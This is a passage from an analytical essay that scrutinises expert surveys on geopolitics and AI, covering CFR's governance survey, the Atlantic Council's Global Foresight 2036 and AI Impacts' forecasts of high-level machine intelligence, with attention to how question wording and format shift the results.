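In another conditional question, CFR asked who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerges by 2035. Respondents could choose the United States and its partners, the European Union, a US-China bilateral agreement, a process led by the United Nations, a coalition of Global South states, a private initiative that states later adopt, or something else. A plurality chose the US-China agreement, but the text of the results page gives no figure. With seven options, a plurality could be as small as 15 percent.

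This time the takeaways article keeps most of the condition. Brandt and Segal call a US-China agreement the option that experts consider most likely "to produce a binding governance agreement", which is close to what respondents chose. They then describe it as "a dim prospect", given the state of relations between the two countries. That is their own judgment, though a quick reader could mistake it for a survey finding. Respondents could have chosen the US-China answer whether they thought a binding framework almost certain or almost impossible.

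In September, after the survey closed, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans must remain involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both steps fall far short of a multilateral framework with binding rules, but they are a reason to keep respondents' answers from May and June separate from the article's assessment of diplomacy, since one can become outdated without the other.

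### Forecasts for 2035 in the present tense

CFR asked how well domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, will have kept pace with AI "by 2035". In the body of the takeaways article, Brandt and Segal correctly report the answer as a forecast, with only 5 percent expecting those institutions to keep up. But the heading above it is in the present tense (governance "is failing"), and according to the introduction, almost all the experts agreed that governments "are failing to keep pace".

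The heading is a reasonable guess about many of the respondents, because someone who expects institutions to have fallen behind by 2035 may well think they are behind already. But a respondent could also think that courts and regulators are coping with the AI of 2026 and will not cope with what comes next, and the survey answers can't be used to distinguish these two groups.

It is also unclear how many respondents expect failure even in 2035. The scale had five steps, from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace", with "neither lagging nor keeping pace" in the middle. If 5 percent chose the favourable answers, the other 95 percent include everyone who chose the middle one. To support "almost all", Brandt and Segal would need the share who chose one of the two lagging answers, which neither text reports. The question also covered "different countries" together, so a respondent who expects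 the EU to keep up and the United States to fall behind had to give one answer for both.

On the results page, Brandt and Segal describe their respondents as "similarly concerned" to the 74 percent of Americans who said in March 2026 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But those Americans were judging their own government's current efforts, while CFR's respondents were forecasting the state of institutions around the world nine years later.

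The other evidence under the heading about failing governance comes from the governance slider, where more than 80 percent of the answers were on the fragmented side. The slider measured what respondents expect, not whether they would consider it a failure. Competing national frameworks could each work tolerably well at home, and some respondents may prefer them to a weak global compromise. At the end of the article, Brandt and Segal write that experts are "nearly unanimous that no one is steering", but CFR did not ask respondents whether anyone was steering.

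### Findings that fit their questions

Several of the published results summarize the answers soundly. On the results page, Brandt and Segal describe the governance scores as low coherence and give the mean, the median and the share below 30, so readers can judge how strong the consensus was. They report the answers about the protests more fully, giving the shares of respondents who expected a shift towards concentration (22 percent), a shift towards diffusion (25 percent) and a minimal effect (54 percent), and noting that only 5 percent foresaw a strong shift in each direction.

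The finding that 75 percent expect nonstate actors to gain leverage also matches its question, except that CFR asked about leverage "relative to states" and the article refers to leverage "over the state". The claim about AI labs differs more from the question. Almost 70 percent chose frontier labs and large technology firms as the kind of nonstate actor likely to gain the most leverage, ahead of armed groups, criminal networks and civil society. Brandt and Segal write that the labs will be "the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035". A group can gain the most leverage without becoming the most powerful, although many respondents would probably have agreed with both claims about the labs.

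Brandt and Segal report the findings on the global distribution of productivity gains more exactly in the takeaways article than on the results page. CFR offered one answer for gains that go to a small number of private actors "regardless of geography" and another for gains that go to advanced economies. In the takeaways article, Brandt and Segal say that they added the two to get 68 percent. On the results page, they report a little more than 50 percent for gains "in the hands of a few in the most developed economies", a phrase that blends the two answers. The lower figure probably refers to only one of the answers, though a reader who sees both texts might think the figures contradict each other.

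Brandt and Segal name job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture as the respondents' top concerns about institutions that lag behind AI. Apart from "other", CFR had offered only one more option, about courts that cannot handle harms caused by AI. The finding is therefore less informative than it seems, because the top concerns include nearly all the options.

The results page also merges two questions about war. Respondents said whether the use of AI in military systems makes great power conflict more or less likely, and they separately ranked four sources of escalation risk, such as autonomous weapons and misread signals. Brandt and Segal report that respondents believe these risks "make great power conflict more likely". Everyone had to rank the four risks, including anyone who thinks AI will make war less likely, so the ranking does not show why people answered the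 other question as they did. The text gives no percentages for either question.

### Three great-power questions without a figure in the text

Neither of the two written accounts covers three of CFR's most newsworthy questions: whether the current course of AI development makes US-China relations more or less stable over the next decade, how likely a binding treaty is by 2035, and what the frontier AI landscape will look like. The results page also has interactive charts, so CFR may have published the figures there.

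The answers to the treaty question would show how likely respondents think a treaty is, which the finding about a US-China agreement leaves out. CFR set a demanding standard. The treaty must be in force, impose legal obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI, and include verification "beyond voluntary reporting", like the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. If most respondents called such a treaty unlikely, they chose a US-China agreement as the driver of something they don't expect to happen. If many called it likely, the headline about failing governance would need rewriting. The pessimistic slider answers suggest "unlikely" but aren't conclusive, because a treaty could be in force among thirty countries without the largest ones.

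The landscape question would be the most useful of the three, because it covers nearly the same ground as the capability slider in a different answer format. Apart from "other", CFR offered five answers:

| Landscape in 2035 | Fewest actors at or near the frontier | Where it could fall on the slider |
|---|---|---|
| US-China duopoly, large gap to everyone else | 2 | Concentrated end |
| US-China duopoly with several near-peer states | 2, with several more close behind | Either half |
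| Genuine multipolarity | 5 | Either half |
| US dominance | 1 | Concentrated end |
| Chinese dominance | 1 | Concentrated end |

Multipolarity is the only answer that allows for dozens of independent frontier powers, so the share of respondents who chose it is a rough upper limit on the share who expect dozens. If 54 percent foresee dozens, at least about half of the respondents should have chosen multipolarity. If only 20 percent did, most of those on the diffusion side of the slider would have meant something else, such as many companies within two countries or a handful of states close behind the leaders. A share of 60 percent would be consistent with the published claim but would not confirm it, because multipolarity can mean as few as five actors.

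If a large share of respondents chose the duopoly with near-peer states from the list, they would also look less like two opposed camps. The slider had no label for a world with two leaders and several close followers, so people who expect one may have placed themselves on either side of the midpoint. In the list, they could all have picked the same answer.

The comparison would not isolate the effect of the answer format, because CFR also changed what it asked about. It went from "actors" to a list that mostly names countries, and from developers who can build frontier systems to those "at or near the frontier". Everyone also answered the slider first, so respondents who tried to be consistent would make the two results more alike. A split-sample experiment would isolate the effect by giving half the respondents the slider and the other half the list, with the same definition of an actor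 in both.

CFR could still show each respondent's two answers together, without naming anyone, by colouring the points in the results page's scatterplot of slider scores to show which landscape each respondent chose. It had told respondents that their estimates might appear as anonymous points in such a chart.

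## The Atlantic Council's survey: who leads depends on the kind of power named

CFR's slider left respondents to decide what sort of actor to count. The Atlantic Council, another US think tank, surveys experts every year about the world ten years ahead. Its latest questionnaire covered five kinds of power separately, and respondents put China first in one and the United States first in the other four.

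The Atlantic Council ran this survey from 14 November to 5 December 2025. It drew the 447 respondents from its own network, so they are a convenience sample, as CFR's were. According to *Global Foresight 2036*, they are citizens of 72 countries, but 231 (52 percent) are US citizens and only one is a citizen of China. About three-quarters are men, and a similar share are over 50.

### One group of experts, six questions about leadership

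The table shows the share of respondents who expect each power to rank first in 2036. Some figures are approximate because the written findings describe them only relative to other figures.

| Kind of power | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall dominance | 7% | 4% | – |
| Military | nearly 75% | at most about 25% | 0% |
| Technological innovation | 47% | 44% | 5% |
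| Diplomatic influence | 38% | 33% | 17% |
| Cultural or soft power | just over 30% | about 16% | 30% |
| Economic | 33% | 58% | 3% |

The figures for overall dominance, 7 and 4 percent, are small because respondents had other choices. About nine in ten expect either a bipolar world, divided into American and Chinese blocs, or a multipolar one with several centres of power. Someone who thinks the United States will have the strongest military and China the strongest economy would naturally choose one of those. The figures show how few respondents expect a single dominant power, but not which country the other 89 percent would put first if they had to pick one. CFR's list of AI landscapes has the same limitation.

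Semafor's headline, *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026), doesn't specify the kind of power. The article says that China will have overtaken the United States economically, which most respondents expect. But only 4 percent expect China to become the world's dominant power, which is what "supplant" suggests.

On technology, the respondents were almost evenly split between the United States and China. If all 447 answered, about 210 named the United States and 197 named China, so China would have led if seven people had switched to it. Even in a simple random sample, a 3-point lead would have a margin of error of about 9 points. "Technological innovation" is also much broader than AI. A respondent who expected American companies to build the best AI models and Chinese companies to lead in batteries, electric cars and solar panels would have had to decide which mattered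 more. The council's ten main findings include no figure for leadership in AI alone.

### Are most respondents wrong about China's economy?

The council published the results with comments from its specialists. Two of them, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the GeoEconomics Center, dispute the finding about the economy, writing that the respondents are "very likely wrong on this one", or at least lack crucial context.

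Their argument is about nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a country's output converted into dollars at market exchange rates. In 2024, US nominal GDP was $10 trillion larger than China's. If both economies kept growing at their 2025 rates, China would take the lead in 2041, five years later than the respondents forecast. Lipsky and Yin add that professional forecasters used to expect an earlier date. Before the pandemic, Bloomberg Economics expected China to pass the United States by the early 2030s, and as late as 2022 Goldman Sachs predicted a date around 2035. Bloomberg moved its date to the mid-2040s in 2023. Most of the survey's respondents may have kept the older view.

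A short calculation shows how much depends on growth. If the US economy has size *U*, China's has size *C*, and China's grows faster by a rate *g* each year, China catches up after about

ln(*U*/*C*) / *g* years.

In 2024, US GDP was roughly $29 trillion and China's $19 trillion, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0.42. To catch up in 2041, 17 years later, China would have to grow about 2.5 percentage points faster than the United States every year, or 3.5 points faster to catch up by 2036. China grew 5 percent in 2024 and the United States 2.8 percent, a difference of 2.2 points. Lipsky and Yin note that some experts put China's true growth in 2025 as low as 2.5 percent, a rate at which China would never catch up if the United States kept growing as it did in 2024.

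Exchange rates make the date less certain than it looks. The growth rates for 2024 are adjusted for inflation, and applying them to nominal GDP assumes that changes in prices and exchange rates cancel out. On the path that leads to 2041, China's economy would be about 88 percent as large as the American one in 2036. If the yuan were 13 percent stronger against the dollar by then, the two economies would be the same size. That is a modest change for a decade. In another comment on the survey, Alisha Chhangani points out that the dollar fell by more than 9 percent against major currencies in 2025 alone. Lipsky and Yin still have the better case on nominal GDP, but it depends partly on a forecast of the exchange rate.

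China's economy is smaller than America's by nominal GDP but larger when GDP is adjusted for price levels. Suppose a haircut costs $30 in Ohio and $8 in Henan. Nominal GDP counts the American haircut almost four times as much, whereas GDP at purchasing power parity counts them equally. China has led by the adjusted measure for about a decade, so by that measure the majority's answer was already true when they gave it. Which measure better reflects "power" depends on what a country is buying. Nominal GDP is a better guide to what it can buy abroad, such as chips or oil, and adjusted GDP to what it can pay for at home, such as soldiers and power stations.

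Economic power could also mean something other than GDP, such as a country's share of world manufacturing or its control over international payments. About 80 percent of respondents expect some rival to reduce the dollar's dominance, but only 21 percent think the Chinese currency will gain the most, fewer than the 34 percent who named cryptocurrency. A respondent who associates economic power with the world's main currency could therefore choose the United States while expecting China to have the larger GDP. Lipsky and Yin have a strong argument against one version of the forecast, but many of the 58 percent may have had another in mind.

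### From "dominant" to "leading"

A yearly survey should show how opinions change, provided that the questions stay the same. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome to 2034*, reported the answers of 288 respondents from late 2023, and the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) those of 357 respondents from late 2024. The figures for the United States look like one continuous series:

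| Kind of power | Late 2023: US dominant | Late 2024: US dominant | Late 2025: US in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 81% | 71% | nearly 75% |
| Technological innovation | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| Economic | 52% | 49% | 33% |
| Diplomatic | 32% | 24% | 38% |

The published descriptions suggest that the council changed the question, so the 11-point drop in the last year may not mean that confidence in American technology fell. For the two earlier surveys, the council reported the share of respondents who expected the United States to be "dominant" in each area and the share who expected it to be dominant in none, so the question was apparently a checklist about one country. The latest results give shares for the United States, China, the EU and Russia, so respondents must have chosen among several powers.

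These changes could have opposite effects. A country can lead without being dominant, so the new question should raise the figures for the United States, but naming China as an alternative should lower them. The result for diplomacy suggests that the first effect can be large. The share who put the United States first rose by 14 points during a year in which President Trump sharply raised tariffs on countries around the world and pressed Denmark over Greenland. Few of the council's experts are likely to have concluded that American diplomacy was growing stronger. More probably, many who would not have called the United States dominant still expected it to have more influence than any other country.

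If the new question could raise one figure that much, the falls in the other figures are not good evidence that respondents changed their minds. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, because the question seems to have been the same in both. In random samples of this size, chance could easily produce the 5-point fall for technology, but not the 10-point fall in expected military dominance.

The council also seems to have changed its question about the shape of the world order. In late 2024, three-quarters of respondents agreed that the world would be multipolar, and 47 percent agreed that it would largely divide into American and Chinese blocs. The two shares add up to 122 percent, so at least 22 percent must have agreed with both. In the latest results, the shares for the different kinds of world order add up to about 100 percent, which suggests that respondents could choose only one.

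### Why the expectation of nuclear war halved

The share of respondents who expect nobody to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years rose from 52 percent in late 2024 to 78 percent in late 2025. The change is far too large to be chance. A change in the mix of nationalities cannot explain it either, because the share of US citizens only fell from 55 to 52 percent, and replacing 3 percent of a sample can move a result by at most 3 points.

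The Atlantic Council suggests that respondents came to see particular actors as less likely to use nuclear weapons. In a comment on the results, Amy Woolf, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, mentions reduced concern about Russia's war in Ukraine as a possible reason. That would explain a fall in the figure for Russia, but the figures for very different actors fell by about half as well:

| Expected to use a nuclear weapon | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
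|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26% | 15% |
| North Korea | 24% | 10% |
| A terrorist group | 19% | 8% |
| Israel | 12% | 5% |
| United States | 5% | 8% |

Events in Ukraine give no obvious reason to worry less about terrorists, but a change in the question's structure could lower all these figures at once. In the earlier surveys, respondents seem to have picked from a list of possible users that also included an answer for no use. Malay Mail's *A brightly glowing future?* (2025) reports 24.2 percent for North Korea and 51.6 percent for no use. For late 2025, the council reports the actors mainly as shares of the 22 percent who expect any use, which suggests that respondents first answered yes or no and only those who said yes saw the list. Someone who reads a list of Russia, North Korea, Israel and terrorist groups may well find one of them plausible, but may say no to a plain yes-or-no question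 because they have to think of the possibilities unaided.

Between the council's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who expected a terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon rose from 3 to 20 percent. Aylward and colleagues noted that the 2023 questionnaire listed terrorist groups as an option, while the 2022 one had only a general category for other states and nonstate actors. They said the change in options may account for some of the rise.

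One result counts against this explanation. The council now also reports the countries that might acquire nuclear weapons as shares of the respondents who expect any new country to acquire them, yet the total who expect this hardly moved (88 percent in late 2024 and 85 percent a year later). Perhaps the question's structure matters less there because most people think of Iran without a prompt. The question about nuclear use probably changed, but the figures don't prove it, and real changes of opinion may have contributed. The figure for the United States rose while the others fell, which probably reflects a real change of opinion.

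The new way of reporting also makes some opinions seem to have shifted when they changed little or not at all. In late 2024, 42 percent of respondents expected Saudi Arabia to acquire nuclear weapons and 40 percent expected South Korea to. The latest figures are 53 and 47 percent, but only among the 85 percent who expect at least one new country to acquire them. Among all respondents, the figures are 45 and 40 percent. The share expecting Iran to acquire them did fall, from 73 to about 56 percent, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme in June 2025.

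### Taiwan and the missing first year

The question about Taiwan seems to have stayed the same, with respondents agreeing or disagreeing that China will try to take the island by force within ten years. In the latest survey, 70 percent agreed, up from 65 percent a year earlier and 50 percent the year before that. The council reads this as "an increasing likelihood of this scenario materializing".

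But these figures are shares of experts who agree, not probabilities, and the comparison starts at the lowest point in the series. Aylward and colleagues reported that 70 percent also agreed in 2022, the survey's first year. The share then fell to 50 percent before rising to 65 and 70, so respondents in late 2025 were as worried as those three years earlier. The last rise, from 65 to 70 percent, could easily be chance. There is better evidence that opinions have become firmer, because the share who strongly agree rose from 15 to 21 percent.

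Part of the dip in 2023 came from people who were unsure. Aylward and colleagues found that more respondents answered "don't know" than the year before. In that survey, 50 percent agreed, 30 percent disagreed and 20 percent took neither side. A year later, 65 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 11 percent took neither side. Among those who took a side, agreement rose about 10 points, from about 63 to 73 percent, compared with 15 points in the published figures.

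### Respondents from the Global South

About 18 percent of the respondents, or roughly 80 people, are citizens of countries in the Global South, a loose term for countries outside the wealthiest industrialised group. They rate China's prospects more highly than the other respondents do. Seventy-six percent of them think China will be the top economic power in 2036, compared with 54 percent of the rest. Sixty percent expect the United States to stay ahead militarily, compared with 76 percent of the rest.

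The economic gap of 22 points would have a range of about 11 to 33 points in random samples of these sizes, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If the two groups had been equally large, the overall share who expect China to lead economically would have been 65 percent instead of 58. The mix of respondents could matter even more for technology, where the two countries are almost level. The council does not break that question down by group, but if Global South respondents leaned towards China as strongly there, adding another 80 of them would have put China first.

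James Mazzarella, of the council's Freedom and Prosperity Center, suggests that these respondents may be reacting to America's economic isolation, its retreat from humanitarian work and its political discord, which may remind them of their own countries' experience with weak institutions. They could also define economic power differently. To someone in Brazil or Chile, whose largest trading partner is China, the leading economic power may be the biggest buyer of their country's exports, whatever its nominal GDP.

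The label "Global South" is also too broad for this group. More than half of its members come from Latin America and the Caribbean. The survey includes four citizens of India, two of Nigeria and one of Indonesia, so it provides very little evidence about opinion in most of Asia and Africa.

### Artificial general intelligence by 2036

Fifty-eight percent of respondents expect the world to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. The questionnaire defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". This definition leaves several things open. "Human beings" could mean an average adult or the best specialist in each field. "Any task" presumably means every task, in which case a system that failed at even one would not qualify. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system must work without help or at a reasonable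 cost, unlike definitions in the surveys of AI researchers.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes, says it is uncertain whether present methods will lead to AGI, and doubts that more data and computing power will necessarily produce "true artificial thinking". This standard differs from the survey's, under which a system that matched people at every cognitive task would count as AGI even if deBlanc-Knowles denied that it truly thinks. Respondents who share her view of AGI may have answered no despite expecting very capable systems.

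The answer format reveals little about when respondents expect AGI. Someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not by the end of 2036 both count towards the 58 percent. The written findings also don't separate the other 42 percent into people who expect no AGI by then and people who don't know. The "don't know" group could be sizable, since 12 percent chose neither "good" nor "bad" when asked what effect AI will have on global affairs (56 percent said good and 32 percent bad).

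In *Welcome to 2036* (2026), the web version of the findings, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues write that expectations of a negative effect are increasing. The share of respondents who expect one rose from 29 to 32 percent in a year, but chance alone could produce a change twice as large.

The AGI forecast also bears on the dispute over China's economy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16 percent of respondents expect both AGI and Chinese economic leadership by 2036. Lipsky and Yin's date of 2041 assumes that both economies keep growing as they did in 2025. Someone who expects machines to match people at every cognitive task by 2036 has little reason to accept that assumption for either country. Economic leadership would then depend heavily on which country put the machines to work first.

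## Surveys of AI researchers: one milestone, two wordings, different dates

Neither CFR nor the Atlantic Council reports a split-sample experiment, so readers have to infer the effect of their wording from the results. Surveys of AI researchers have included such experiments since 2016, and the effects are large. In the 2023 survey, one change in question format doubled the expected time until machines outperform people at every task. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added about 70 years to the forecast.

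AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third and compares it with the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a related 2019 survey by a partly overlapping team. In all four surveys, the teams asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

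| Survey | People invited | Replies | Even odds of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 2060 |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 2047 |

These dates record what researchers believed at the time. The most recent answers are from October 2023, several generations of models ago. Two years later, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented them as news because the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had just appeared.

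AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its results do not seem to have been published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described them as "coming soon" in October 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, uses the 2023 figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this finding does not update the forecast dates.

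### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent to a timing question gives three dates, each paired with a probability. The survey team fits a smooth curve to these three points, which gives a probability for every other year. The team then averages all respondents' curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100 percent. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, determine how early and how steeply it rises. Fitting the curve means finding the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the three points.

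Suppose a respondent puts the chance of HLMI at 30 percent within 10 years, 50 percent within 20 and 75 percent within 40. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 29 fits her answers almost perfectly. With a shape of 1, the probability of HLMI within *t* years is simply

1 − e^(−*t*/29),

which gives 29, 50 and 75 percent for her three dates. It also gives figures she never stated, such as 16 percent within 5 years and 90 percent within 67.

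A more sceptical respondent might have a curve of the same shape that reaches 50 percent only after 100 years. The average of the two curves reaches 50 percent after about 41 years, when the first respondent's curve is at 75 percent and the sceptic's is at 25 percent. Neither respondent named that date, and it is well short of 60 years, the midpoint between their own dates. The 2047 figure is an average of this kind, so it does not mean that half of the researchers expected HLMI by 2047. The same average curve reaches 10 percent in 2027.

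Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently, taking the median shape and median scale across respondents to reduce the influence of extreme answers. When they applied this method to the 2016 data, the date moved from 2061 to 2058. Neither method can represent someone who sees a real chance that HLMI will never arrive, because a gamma curve always approaches 100 percent. When respondents to the 2023 survey wrote "never", AI Impacts entered 100 million years.

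### Fixing the years or fixing the probabilities

The respondent in the example answered a fixed-years question, which gives three dates and asks for the probability at each. A fixed-probabilities question instead gives 10, 50 and 90 percent and asks how many years it will take for the milestone's probability to reach each level. If she were perfectly consistent, she would answer 3, 20 and 67 years, which would produce the same curve. The two formats are therefore equivalence frames.

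AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to each format. In 2023, those with fixed years gave even odds of HLMI after 34 years, and those with fixed probabilities after 17. The direction was the same in every survey:

| Survey | Time to even odds of HLMI with fixed probabilities, compared with fixed years |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 29% shorter |
| 2019 | About 43% shorter (published as 57%) |
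| 2022 | Shorter, with no figure in the 2023 paper |
| 2023 | 50% shorter |

Zhang and colleagues write that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57 percent shorter in 2019, but their regression implies a reduction of about 43 percent. They modelled the logarithm of the number of years and found a coefficient of −0.570 for that format. Raising e to that power gives about 0.57, which means the timelines were 57 percent as long. Zhang and colleagues seem to have read the coefficient itself as a percentage change, an approximation that works only for small effects.

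The size of the 2019 effect is also uncertain. With 289 respondents, the 95 percent range runs from about 17 to 61 percent shorter. Zhang and colleagues tested many possible influences on the forecasts, and they ask anyone who cites the results to mention that none would remain significant after Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that run many tests. The 2016 result, a coefficient of −0.34, was only just significant on its own. But there is little doubt that the effect exists, because Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in all their questions about timing and in their pilot studies, and the 2023 survey found it again in a much larger sample.

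Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The published date of 2047 falls between the 2040 that fixed-probability questions alone would have produced and the 2057 that fixed-year questions alone would have produced. An organisation that could ask only one version would have published one of those two dates, and its readers would not have known that the other version could give a different answer.

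The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast from 2022 to 2023, though the drop attracted much more attention. The drop still reflects a change in opinion, or at least in respondents, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Grace and colleagues also compared the two years using only respondents who were given fixed probabilities, and found a drop far too large to be due to chance.

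The cause of the effect is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues call for research on it. Curve fitting could explain part of it. If a respondent gives HLMI a 30 percent chance within 40 years, researchers have to extrapolate from a fitted curve to estimate when she would put the chance at 50 percent. When the question fixes the probabilities instead, she gives that date herself. The dates in the question may also influence answers, since mentioning 40 years could suggest that HLMI might well take that long.

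### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts gave a separate random group a question about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, respondents were to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Both questions also told them to leave aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The dates in Grace and colleagues are nevertheless far apart:

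| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap at even odds was 77 years in the first survey, 104 in the second and 69 in the third, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and deciding what to do when something goes wrong. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same is true of every other occupation. So HLMI seems to imply full automation, which should then arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because "every task" may include things that no one does for a living.

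Respondents may have thought of a job as more than a list of tasks, but that does little to justify a gap of 69 years. A lawyer, for example, has to decide which task comes next, notice when a case has changed and keep the whole case in mind. These are also things that a worker does, so a machine that couldn't do them would not outperform people at every task.

Different people answered the two questions (1,714 and 774 in 2023), so the respondents did not contradict themselves. Because AI Impacts chose the groups at random, the difference must come from the questions and what surrounded them. AI Impacts also estimated the timeline indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it and projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for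 full automation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* understates the puzzle by attributing the wrong definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts survey. It compares full automation with a machine that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person, and a long delay between those two milestones would be unsurprising. The "most human professions" definition comes from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom. Grace and colleagues deliberately replaced it in the AI Impacts survey with a stricter one that covers all tasks.

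### Which difference between the questions matters?

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who feared a world war or an economic collapse could therefore give a later date for full automation. In the 2023 survey, the estimated chance of HLMI was 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, which implies roughly 30 percent by 2037. The estimated chance of full automation by 2037 was only 10 percent. If the instruction alone caused this difference, respondents must have thought that disruption would prevent full automation in about two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise happen by 2037. That expectation would be extreme, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

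Respondents asked about occupations also answered other questions first. Before giving a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. These respondents had therefore just thought about some of the jobs hardest to automate, often close to their own work, whereas those asked about HLMI had only the general phrase "every task".

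Results from 2016 suggest that such examples matter. The table shows how many years researchers thought it would take for the milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, grouped by which of two regions they took their first degree in.

| Region of first degree | Surgeon | HLMI | AI researcher | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 31 | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 41 | 74 | 124 | 169 |

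In both regions, the date for automating AI researchers was at least 50 years later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does. The gap thus appears even when the question is about one occupation, though not for surgeons. People who thought about "every task" probably did not think specifically about AI research, or they would have given a later date. The figures are rough, since fewer than a hundred people in the whole survey answered the question about full automation. The Asian group even gave an impossible order, with machines replacing every occupation five years before they replaced AI researchers.

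Fear of disruption does not explain this pattern well. The questions about surgeons and AI researchers both lacked the reassuring instruction, but the Asian group's date for surgeons was only about a year later than its date for HLMI, and the North American group's date for surgeons was 33 years earlier than its date for HLMI.

Respondents may also have applied a stricter standard to jobs than to tasks. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems would be able to do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, but 99 percent only within 50. Someone who reads "every task" loosely, as nearly everything, could therefore give a date decades earlier than someone who has just named the occupation she thinks would be hardest to automate.

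The 2019 survey suggests that many respondents read definitions loosely. Zhang and colleagues asked their newly contacted respondents about a much easier milestone, at which machines do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They found even odds of reaching it within 41 years, almost the same as the 42 years they calculated for the stricter definition in 2016. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed every respondent the thresholds in ascending order, which makes the contrast obvious and invites later dates for higher thresholds. When people see only one definition, as in the 2016 and 2019 surveys, they may respond to the general idea of human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact standard.

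Respondents may also have misread the questions in more specific ways. Grace and colleagues say their experience with testing suggests that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may consider when employers will replace their staff, although the question tells them not to. A hospital could take decades to accept a robot surgeon, and respondents can more easily forget such delays when the question is about tasks in general.

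The experiments so far show that the two sets of questions produce different dates, but not which of the differences between them is responsible. A larger split-sample experiment could identify it. The organisers would ask half of the respondents about tasks and half about occupations, and within each half they would independently randomise whether to include the preceding questions and the instruction about disruption. With as many respondents as in 2023, about 350 people would see each of the eight versions, roughly the number who took part in the entire 2016 survey.

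Until someone runs it, neither 2047 nor 2116 can serve as the single forecast of AI researchers in 2023. The evidence gives some reason to prefer 2047, the HLMI date, as a summary of their general expectations and to treat 2116 as a sign that those expectations weaken when researchers consider particular jobs. But respondents who have thought about particular jobs may have given the more considered answer.

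### Who replied

The AI Impacts surveys have a clearer population than CFR's, because anyone can list the authors at a conference. The organisers invited all of them, or a random half in 2022. The response rate was 21 percent in 2016, 20 percent in 2019 and 15 percent in 2023. The 2019 rate overstates how many people answered the questions about timing, since 214 of the 524 respondents skipped them. After a few more exclusions, the 2019 HLMI date is based on answers from 289 people, or 11 percent of those invited.

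People with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. To help prevent this, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitations only as the future of AI progress. It also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. But the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have learned that the questions would cover human extinction.

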